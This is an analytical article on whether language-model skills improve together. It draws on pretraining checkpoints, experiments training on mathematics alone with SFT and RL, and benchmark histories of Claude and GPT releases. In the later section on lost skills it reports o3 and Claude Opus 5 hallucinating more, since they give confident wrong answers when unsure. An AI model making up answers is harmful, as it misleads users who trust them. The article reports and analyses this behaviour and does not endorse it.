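*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers a possible reason for the shared order. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it normally falls throughout training. On some tasks, models of any size do no better than guessing until their loss drops below a certain threshold. If the threshold is 2.5 for one task and 2.2 for another, a model with a loss of 2.4 has begun to improve at the first but is still guessing at the second. Every model whose loss falls below both thresholds would then acquire the two skills in the same order but at different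 times, even though both depend on the same loss.

A stable order thus implies that skills develop at different times, so at any given moment some are improving and others are flat, though most improve in the end. *ZGCM-1* (2026) shows this on familiar benchmarks. It reports scores on 11 benchmarks for 54 checkpoints from one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model developed at Zhongguancun Academy. Each figure below is an average over five neighbouring checkpoints, in percent. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

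| Benchmark | Start of training | Around 1.0 trillion tokens | Around 2.5 trillion tokens | End, 4.2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 50.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.0 |

Scores on all 11 benchmarks rose between the start and the end. But from 1.0 to 2.5 trillion tokens, GSM8K gained 18 points while WinoGrande gained almost nothing. After that, GSM8K's gains slowed and HumanEval gained another 7 points. The developers tested WinoGrande with at most 200 questions, so they could have missed a real gain of two or three points, but not an 18-point gain.

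GSM8K and WinoGrande scores still have a correlation of 0.94 across the four columns, even though WinoGrande hardly changed for 1.5 trillion tokens while GSM8K rose.

Comparing checkpoints controls for less than it seems to, because the training data can change during a run. At about 1.0 trillion tokens in this run, the developers increased the share of mathematics and code in the training text and added a collection of reasoning material. The rise in GSM8K scores after that point may reflect the new data more than a general improvement.

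### Skills that fall

Performance on some tasks gets worse during pretraining. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested eight sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints each on 12 tasks. On five of the tasks, accuracy clearly fell with more training, and it fell further in larger models. On three others, it fell only in the largest one or two models.

In one of the five tasks, the model must finish a famous quotation with an unexpected word. In another, TruthfulQA, it must prefer true statements to popular misconceptions. The most likely continuation is the wrong answer in both, so a model that predicts ordinary text better can do worse. The researchers chose the 12 tasks because larger models were already known to do worse on them, so the five out of 12 doesn't show how common such declines in performance are. They also counted 64 combinations of size and checkpoint as separate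 observations in their significance tests, which is pseudo-replication.

*LLM360* (2023) reports results for 360 checkpoints of Amber, which belongs to a different family and is one of the models that Liu and colleagues later used. The TruthfulQA score fell here too, while scores on HellaSwag and ARC, which test common sense and school science, rose throughout.

Other falls are temporary. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model has to continue with Mary, the name that appears only once. Early in training, Pythia-160M was at chance, choosing correctly between the two names about half the time. Its accuracy fell to 31.7% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and later rose to almost 100%. Over the same period, its loss on ordinary text improved at every checkpoint, from 3.73 at step 1,000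 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The same thing happened in all nine further runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, where the lowest accuracy averaged 27.7%.

Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the cause to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads learn early to copy the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' output with an average from other sentences, the model's preference shifted towards the right name. Another head, which later suppresses the repeated name, had barely developed at the early checkpoint. Copying its fully trained parameters into that checkpoint was enough to produce 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring, depending on model size.

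In this case a new ability made the model worse at a task until another ability caught up. The model was only guessing before, so its score of 31.7% reflects a wrong preference it has learned rather than a skill it has lost. The low point comes in about the first 2% of training, so nobody comparing finished models would see it.

Some skills disappear for good, at least in small or unusual models. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that a model with 11.5 million parameters can learn a grammatical rule and then lose it before training ends, with no sign in the loss. In a much larger run described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), scores on MMLU and WinoGrande began to decline about halfway through training on 1.2 trillion tokens, while the loss held steady or kept falling. Both are standard benchmarks rather than tasks chosen because models get worse at them. But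 the model had a special design meant to make it easier to interpret, and its developers traced the decline and other problems to their own choices, such as an overly aggressive masking schedule.

Skills can therefore fall during pretraining. Most of the known declines are brief, come from unusual models, or involve tasks where the obvious answer is wrong, so ordinary skills still usually end a pretraining run higher than they began.

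### A diet of everything

These results can't tell us whether improving one skill improves another, because pretraining text covers many subjects at once. Any billion tokens may include arithmetic, program code, novels and arguments about grammar. The shared bundle of training data caused the same problem earlier, but here the bundle is most of the public web.

*ZGCM-1* comes closer to measuring the effect of an intervention, because it compares two models that differ mainly in the order of their training text. Each was trained on 10 billion tokens with the same mix of data. One received the documents in random order, and the other received general text sorted from simple to complex vocabulary, with mathematics and code spread evenly throughout. The model trained on sorted text predicted mathematical text slightly better, at 0.94 bits per byte compared with 0.97 (lower is better), but predicted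 the text of MMLU questions worse, at 1.12 compared with 1.03. So the order of the text can help one skill and harm another. However, this was one pair of runs with about 0.2% as much training as the full model, and the sorted data also left out some garbled documents.

Model size is another limit. The largest model in the study by Liu and colleagues had 13 billion parameters, and skills may behave differently in larger ones. Michaelov and Bergen cite results from a series of Anthropic models whose 13- and 52-billion-parameter versions began to get worse at three tasks on which Pythia had shown no clear pattern.

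Forming plurals and copying strings are also very different from the skills that worry forecasters. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of a closer skill, fixing real software bugs, at nine checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model. The model's developers trained it in five stages and added records of agents at work to its training data from the third stage onwards. If its bug-fixing improves after that, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the model became more capable in general or learned from those records.

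## One base model trained only on mathematics

A more direct test of the lineage claim is to train one base model on a single subject and measure its other skills before and after. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. They trained separate copies with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They then tested each copy on 12 benchmarks, eight of them outside mathematics.

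### How the two methods change a model

SFT teaches by imitation. The researchers gave each problem to a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which wrote out its reasoning and an answer. They threw away the solutions with wrong answers and trained the copy to reproduce the rest, one token at a time. For a problem $x$ with a solution $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

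which means making each token of the solution more probable, given the ones before it. A filler word such as "Hmm" counts as much as the number that solves the problem, so the copy acquires the larger model's habits along with its mathematics.

In RL the copy writes its own solutions. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program checked only the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

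$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The method makes attempts with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable, and it limits the size of each update. A problem has no effect if all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong. Because the copy is not given correct solutions, training mostly strengthens approaches it already uses some of the time.

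### The same questions, opposite results

Each figure is a score in percent. The SFT column is for the copy that imitated solutions with long reasoning.

| Benchmark | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
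| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
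| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies improved on AIME 2024, by 39 and 43 points. That test has only 30 questions, so the difference between the two gains could easily be chance. The RL copy scored higher than the base model on all 12 benchmarks, although its gain of 0.8 points on IFEval is too small to distinguish from no change. But the SFT copy scored lower than the base model on seven, including one of the four mathematics benchmarks.

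Another copy was trained to imitate solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote without long reasoning. It gained only three points on AIME 2024 but still fell to 41.4 on IFEval and 3.3 on HaluEval, so the losses don't seem to require a large gain in mathematics.

The leaderboard data gave weak evidence that tuning can help one skill and harm another, but those models came from different developers. Here every copy began with the same weights, so differences between developers can't explain the results. It is still uncertain which feature of each method mattered. SFT used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 50 times that of RL. The RL copy learned from about 1.1 million of its own attempts (140 rounds of 512 problems, with 16 attempts at each), while the SFT copies went one and a half times through a set of at most 47,000 solutions. There was also only one training run of each kind, so it is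 unknown how much another run would have differed.

### An index that magnifies small numbers

The paper's average of 60.0 for the RL copy on science, programming, planning and healthcare is a mistake, because the four scores average 51.0. The individual scores are also a better guide than the summary measure that Huan and colleagues propose, the transferability index. If training changes the score on benchmark $b$ from $s_b$ to $t_b$, the relative gain is $t_b/s_b - 1$. The index compares the average relative gain in a group of benchmarks with the average in mathematics:

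$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average of } (t_b/s_b - 1) \text{ in the group}}{\text{average of } (t_b/s_b - 1) \text{ in mathematics}}$$

An index of 100 means the skills in the group rose by the same percentage as mathematics, and a negative index means they fell while mathematics rose.

The index divides by the gain in mathematics, so it becomes very large when that gain is small. The copy trained to imitate short solutions has an index of +741.5 for the four benchmarks in science, programming, planning and healthcare, even though its scores fell on two of them. Its average gain was only 18% in mathematics and 134% on those four benchmarks.

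Nearly all of that 134% comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored so low that the relative gain was 548%. Without ACPBench, the index for this copy would be about −25. For the copy with long reasoning, the formula gives 86 with ACPBench and roughly zero without it, and for the RL copy it gives 84 and 15. (The paper prints 68.6 and 79.6 for these two copies, but those values can't be reproduced from its own scores.) By the formula with ACPBench included, SFT transferred slightly better than RL to this group of skills, even though SFT made programming, one of those skills, worse.

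Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 published models and report the index for 15 tuned ones. On the four benchmarks that need little reasoning (CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval), all nine SFT models have a negative index and five of the six RL models have a positive one. The two groups had different starting points, which weakens this apparent confirmation of the experiment. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all six RL models started from base models. Qwen2.5-7B scores 80.0 on IFEval in its instruction-tuned version and 47.4 as a base model, so the scores of most SFT models could fall by more points.

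An RL model with 1.5 billion parameters has the highest index in this group, 104.5. Its score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 on CoQA and from 1.1 to 2.1 on HaluEval, and fell slightly on the other two benchmarks.

Two of the larger models in the audit do not fit the pattern. DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model, rose from 10.7 to 57.0 on AIME 2024 and fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval. LIMO-32B, an SFT model, rose from 16.7 to 56.7 on AIME 2024 and fell only from 79.1 to 75.9 on IFEval. The choice of SFT or RL is therefore not enough to predict how other skills will change.

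### A new skill, or an answer in the right form?

A benchmark score depends on whether the answer is right and also on whether the scoring program can recognise it. If a fraction $f$ of a model's answers are in the required form, and a fraction $q$ of those are right, the score is

$$S = f q$$

A base model has only learned to continue text. It may keep writing after giving the answer, or never state one clearly. Training it to finish every mathematics problem with a definite answer could raise $f$ on many benchmarks at once without changing $q$.

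The ACPBench result looks like a case of this. The questions are multiple-choice, and the base model's score of 10.7 is lower than guessing would get even with nine options per question. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same base model on ACPBench with a different set-up, and it scored 54.3. If 54.3 is the model's accuracy on answers in an acceptable form, a score of 10.7 means only about 20% of its answers were in that form. When Cheng and colleagues trained the model on mathematics with RL, its score rose to 66.1, a gain of 12 points, compared with 55 in the first result.

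Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on mathematics alone, and its average over 12 other benchmarks rose from 33.8 to 43.8. About eight of those ten points come from three benchmarks on which the base model had scored between 9 and 23. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, its score rose from 9.2 to 45.7. Mathematics problems can't have taught it that much law or history, so the base model must already have had most of the knowledge.

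The losses raise the same doubt. In HaluEval the model has to tell factual content from false, so a model that had merely lost this ability would score around 50 by guessing, not 2.3. Huan and colleagues also tested Alibaba's post-trained version of Qwen3-14B. With the same weights, it scored 5.5 on HaluEval when they prompted it to reason at length and 70.7 when they did not. But long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT copy that imitated short solutions did almost as badly.

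One example from the paper shows how a mathematical habit can spoil an unrelated task. The model had to write a resignation email, but first repeat the request word for word. The SFT copy broke this rule immediately by thinking aloud about what the user wanted. It then repeated itself for thousands of tokens and never wrote the email. The RL copy repeated the request and wrote a polite letter, though it put the title after "Subject:" instead of in the required brackets.

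Answering in the right form is useful to users, but once a model does this, further mathematics training can't raise its planning score by improving the form of its answers.

Some of the transfer does seem genuine. The base model already did reasonably well on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, so it had less to gain from improving the form of its answers. The RL copy still gained 15 points on GPQA Diamond and 11 on LiveCodeBench. Cheng and colleagues found smaller gains, of 5 and 6 points respectively, after their own RL training. Science questions and programming both involve working through a problem in steps, so they are among the skills most likely to benefit from practice in mathematics.

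### Weaker transfer in the follow-up

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested the same 14-billion-parameter copies on narrower skills and trained smaller models in the same way. Their benchmark covers calculation, listing all possible cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Its questions test these skills in mathematics, science, coding and tasks that need little reasoning, such as writing and summarising.

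SFT produced uneven skill profiles. The 4-billion-parameter model became about three times as good as its base model at finding errors in mathematics, but worse than the base model at listing cases and simulation. RL produced more even profiles, and in the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) all five skills improved during training in both mathematics and physics. Neither method's gains transferred much to tasks outside reasoning, and Bai and colleagues describe the RL model's gains beyond mathematics as limited.

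An even profile is weaker evidence for the lineage claim than it seems, because a model that had gained nothing would also keep its original profile. The answer format is also a problem, because every question included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, a convention of mathematics problems, and the scoring counted only the boxed answer.

### A replication in which RL forgets

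Cheng and colleagues nearly repeated the original experiment, with the same base model, collection of problems and RL method, and with SFT on solutions from the same larger model. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already tuned to follow instructions. These are some of their results for RL on mathematics alone.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
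|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

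Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and declined on six. The declines on IFEval and HaluEval contradict the original experiment, in which the RL copy improved slightly on both. The mathematics results also differ, with SFT taking Qwen to 63.0 on AIME 2024 in the replication, compared with 33.1 from RL. The replication trained for 200 rounds instead of 140 and tested the models somewhat differently, which may explain part of this. Still, a single run of each method is weak evidence, since two nearly identical experiments produced opposite changes in instruction-following.

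Gemma declined on ten of the 14, and on eight it moved in the opposite direction from Qwen. We might expect this if much of Qwen's improvement came from learning to answer in the right form, which Gemma could already do. However, Gemma gained only about two points on average in mathematics, so there was less improvement to transfer. Its SFT version did worse than the original on all 14.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses by supposing that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL on mathematics strengthens the strategies that work there. In an idealised version of their theory, only the favoured strategies survive, and the chance of using a valid strategy on a new task becomes

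$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{valid}) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured and valid})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured})}$$

Mathematics training can help with one task and harm another by changing a single habit. Suppose the base model works at length on 30% of its attempts and answers immediately on the other 70%, and that training makes it work at length every time. Its chance of using a valid strategy then rises from 30% to 100% on a planning puzzle that requires long working, but falls from 70% to zero on a task that requires an immediate answer.

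They found some support for this in the solutions. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 attempts by the base model with 16 by the RL model. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Still, 13% of the RL model's attempts used a strategy that the base model hadn't used on that question, although the base model might have used it if given more attempts.

A separate run added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics problems. As expected, its programming scores were higher than after training on mathematics alone, but its AIME 2024 score was also higher, at 46.2 compared with 33.1. The AIME gain may reflect transfer from coding to mathematics or variation between runs. The IFEval score fell further, to 56.7.

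### Amount of training and choice of subject

Several studies from 2026 examine whether RL itself protects the other skills. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* supports the original result. In its controlled comparison of two smaller Qwen models trained on identical data, SFT sometimes damaged general skills while RL did not. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reproduced the poor transfer from SFT on mathematics when training was short, but longer training gave a different result.

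Hou and colleagues suspected that the usual comparison is unfair to SFT, because RL learns from many attempts at each problem and SFT from one solution. With one solution per problem, their SFT models matched RL in mathematics but trailed it on other benchmarks. Most of that gap disappeared when they increased the training set to about 39,000 correct solutions, the number that RL had produced. When they added 98,000 incorrect attempts, so that SFT and RL trained on the same number of attempts, SFT did about as well as RL on the other benchmarks. They suggest that a wrong attempt may still contain correct steps.

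The best SFT model did better than the RL model outside mathematics. But 90% of its training data consisted of the RL model's answers, so this approach required running RL first. The result shows that imitation can preserve other skills if the examples resemble what the model would write anyway, but not that SFT on a stronger model's solutions preserves them as well as RL does.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model is trained with RL on a single subject, the gains and losses in other subjects differ markedly depending on the training subject. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares RL on mathematics with RL on ordinary chat requests, where a second model scores the answers. Training on chat improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Rewarding only answers that a program can check also improved performance on open-ended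 tasks, but those gains soon levelled off.

RL on one task can also badly damage a model's skill at another. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), RL on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, reduced a model's success rate in a simulated online shop by 56%. The reduction was only 11% when earlier SFT had included the shopping task, but that SFT made the skills it did not cover more vulnerable to loss. So the effect of a new round of training depends partly on earlier rounds.

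These controlled experiments all used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and larger models may retain more. Within that range, the losses are evidence against a purely "deep" world, in which work on one skill raises them all, while the gains in science and programming are evidence against a purely "contingent" one.

Mathematics training has no fixed number like $m$ in the two-skill example of mutualism, which set how much a gain in one skill added to the other. In the original experiment, SFT raised the model's AIME 2024 score by 39 points but lowered its instruction-following score by 27, while RL raised the AIME score by 43 points and left instruction-following almost unchanged. A forecaster would need to know how developers had produced the gain in mathematics to predict even the direction of change in the model's other skills.

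## Successive releases of a commercial model family

Forecasters most want to understand commercial model families, whose releases have public dates and scores. To compare releases fairly, one evaluator has to give each the same test under the same conditions. For example, Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes this gap, which is larger than most releases' gains over their predecessors, to different settings.

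### Claude Opus from 4 to 4.8

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1*, *Claude Opus 4.5*, *Claude Opus 4.6*, *Claude Opus 4.7* and *Claude Opus 4.8*. All are percentages except the index, and a dash marks a missing score. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, OTIS Mock AIME consists of competition mathematics problems, and SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short factual questions.

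| | Opus 4, May 2025 | Opus 4.1, Aug 2025 | Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Opus 4.7, Apr 2026 | Opus 4.8, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 143 | 145 | 152 | 156 | 157 | 160 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76 | 77 | 86 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71 | 73 | 77 | 79 | 83 | — |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 64 | 69 | 86 | — | — | — |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | — | 2 | 5 | 27 | 32 | 56 |
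| Mystery Game Puzzles | — | 21 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 36 |
| Chess Puzzles | — | — | 14 | 21 | 41 | 52 |
| SimpleQA Verified | — | — | 46 | 47 | 52 | 53 |

The seven tests allow 25 comparisons between one release and the next. The score rose in 24 of them and fell in one, by a single point on GPQA Diamond. Outside the table, the score fell from 14% to 13% on a third game test between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and stayed at 28% on a test with images. Over this year, the Opus family comes close to satisfying both weaker versions of the lineage claim, that no skill falls and that every skill rises.

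The gains were very uneven, though. Opus 4.5 solved two of the 41 private problems in the current version of FrontierMath Tier 4, and Opus 4.8 solved 23. Over the same three steps, the SimpleQA Verified score rose by seven points. Two of those steps were a single point each, too little to distinguish from no change even with 1,000 questions. Chess scores rose by 38 points, yet they correlate with SimpleQA scores at 0.99 across the four releases.

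Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so this doesn't refute the strongest version of the claim, that each skill rises by as much as the cross-model trend predicts. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software are more useful because they compare Claude with what is typical of other models. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude are above their general index in software and below it in mathematics. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of it in mathematics, closer than earlier models. Epoch says only that the gap "may be narrowing". If it is, Claude's mathematics has risen by more than the trend would predict from its general level.

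### GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's models show clearer declines over a shorter period. These figures come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, *GPT-5.1* and *GPT-5.2*. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, and ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | GPT-5.1, Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 151 | 155 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86 | 88 | 91 |
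| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 68 | 74 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 91 | 89 | — |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25 | 24 | — |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 18 | — |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 22 | — | 32 |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | — | 19 | 23 |
| Chess Puzzles | — | 42 | 48 |
| SimpleQA Verified | — | 48 | 37 |

GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 on two of the five tests in the table that both models took, and worse on three. It also scored 73% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles, up from GPT-5's 66%. The largest fall, six points in software, is about twice the chance error we would expect with roughly 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 regained all six points, so the fall is weak evidence of a lost skill. Enterprise DNA's copy of Epoch's data extends two rows to GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, which scored 93% on GPQA Diamond and 77% on SWE-bench Verified.

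The fall from 48% to 37% on SimpleQA Verified is too large to be due to chance. The drop is about five times the chance error expected with 1,000 questions.

### Why the index can't settle the question

GPT-5.2's index is four points higher than GPT-5.1's, even though its score for factual recall is 11 points lower. This can happen because the index looks for one capability value that fits all of a model's scores as well as possible. Suppose that the fitting method is least squares, and that near the model's current level, one more index point raises the expected score on benchmark $b$ by $k_b$ percentage points. If the model's actual scores change by small amounts $\Delta s_b$, its index changes by about

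$$\Delta C = \frac{\sum_b k_b\, \Delta s_b}{\sum_b k_b^2}$$

The table has scores for both models on five tests. GPT-5.2 gained 3, 6, 4 and 6 points on four of them and lost 11 on the fifth. If every $k_b$ were 1, the four gains would raise the index by 3.8 points and the loss would lower it by 2.2, for a net rise of 1.6. Epoch's figure is larger because the slopes are not all 1 and the index can include tests that only one of the two models took.

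Small changes in the index are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a value of 147, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The one-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is therefore no evidence of overall improvement.

Epoch also re-estimates every model's index whenever it adds new results, so a model's value can change even if the model has not. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Epoch put Opus 5 at 159 when it was released in July 2026. Opus 4.8 is now at 160, so comparing these two figures would make the newer model look slightly worse. In an edition of Epoch AI's *Models* that includes both, Opus 5 is at 162 and Opus 4.8 is at 158.

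### Later releases and the ceiling

Scores from ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI puzzles, extend both records. ARC-AGI-1 is easier than ARC-AGI-2, while ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to discover. The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the two 2025 scores come from Epoch. Claude Fable is a more capable line than Opus.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
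|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 98.5 | 93.3 | — |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 98.5 | 89.2 | — |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 97.5 | 90.0 | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 66 | 10 | — |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 73 | 18 | — |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
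| GPT-6, September 2026 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish the best models. Between June and November 2026, ten releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored exactly 98.5%, and none scored higher. Fable 5 was already at that level, which left Fable 5.1 no room to improve. Fable 5.1 scored one point lower on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.8 points higher on ARC-AGI-2, so the drop on ARC-AGI-1 is not good evidence of a lost skill.

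ARC-AGI-2 was useful for longer. GPT-5.5, which came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, scored 85.0% according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. That left only 15 points for later releases to gain. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the earlier models were instead near the floor, so a developer could have improved a model's advanced mathematics without enabling it to solve one more problem. If one test is near its ceiling and another is near its floor, two skills can appear to improve at different times even though they improve together.

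### Lost skills and changed habits

A lower score may mean that the model has lost an ability, that it could respond in either of two ways and now responds differently, or that the test has changed. A well-known case of changed behaviour is OpenAI's April 2025 results for o3 and its predecessor o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports the results, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Accuracy rose from 0.47 for o1 to 0.59 for o3, but the hallucination rate, or how often a model makes up an answer, rose from 0.16 to 0.33.

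The PersonQA figures make more sense as shares of all the questions. OpenAI describes the test as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but in that case the accuracy and hallucination rates should add up to about 1, and they add up to 0.63 for o1 and 0.92 for o3.

| Out of 100 questions | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 59 |
| Wrong | 16 | 33 |
| No answer | 37 | 8 |

On this reading, o3 answered 29 more questions than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. We would expect this from a model that knows at least as much as its predecessor and guesses more often when unsure. Users may well be worse off, since a confident false answer can do more harm than no answer, but o3 had not lost any knowledge that this test can detect.

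Claude Opus 5 changed in a similar way. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

Models can differ enough in how often they guess to ruin a comparison of their knowledge. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% when the prompt contained only the question. In August 2026 Epoch added a sentence telling models that a guess was more useful than "I don't know", and it retired all scores measured without that sentence. Across the models it tested again, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

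This makes it unlikely that reluctance to answer explains GPT-5.2's lower score. The model probably recalled fewer facts than GPT-5.1, so this is the best candidate for a lost skill in either family. But OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that GPT-5.2 hallucinates less than GPT-5.1, with 30% fewer responses containing errors on a sample of real ChatGPT queries. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI let the models search for information, which reduces the need to remember it, while Epoch tested unaided recall. A forecaster who treated "factual accuracy" as one skill would draw opposite conclusions from the two tests.

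### When the test changes

In March 2026 OpenAI raised the score of a model it had already released. *Introducing GPT-5.4* lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, and a footnote gives the earlier figure as 64.7%. The increase came from a new API setting. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, which is one point above the new figure but about ten points above the old one.

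The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. The gain over GPT-5.6's 7.8% is therefore 55 or 92 points, depending on the harness.

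Sometimes it is unclear whether a score rose or fell between releases. On MirrorCode, a programming test, Epoch's figures for Opus 4.7 include both 43% and 31%, perhaps because it repeated or revised the test. The previous release, Opus 4.6, scored 33%, so the score either rose ten percentage points or fell two.

According to Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), Epoch changed its chess test because outside auditors found that several Claude configurations often used up their token allowance without submitting a move. Those failures counted as wrong answers, so a release that reasoned more briefly could have improved its score without playing any better. The second version, from October 2026, prompts a model to continue and finally asks it for an immediate answer. Epoch re-ran every model it could and stopped showing the old scores, which are not exactly comparable with the new ones. GPT-5.6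 Sol's 64% from July, listed in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), therefore can't be used to extend the chess row for the GPT series.

The scores being compared also have to come from the same level of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores on ARC-AGI-2 of 90.4% at the model's maximum effort and 88.3% one level lower. Because time was short, ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 only at the lower level, so the table's two scores for Opus 5 on these tests come from different effort levels.

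### Skills behind safeguards

Developers also add safeguards that prevent the public from using some of a model's skills. If a model can solve a share $s$ of the tasks in a test and refuses a share $p$ of them regardless of difficulty, it scores $(1-p)s$. A release that can solve 80% of hacking tasks but refuses three-quarters of them therefore scores 20%, lower than a predecessor that could solve only 50% but refused none.

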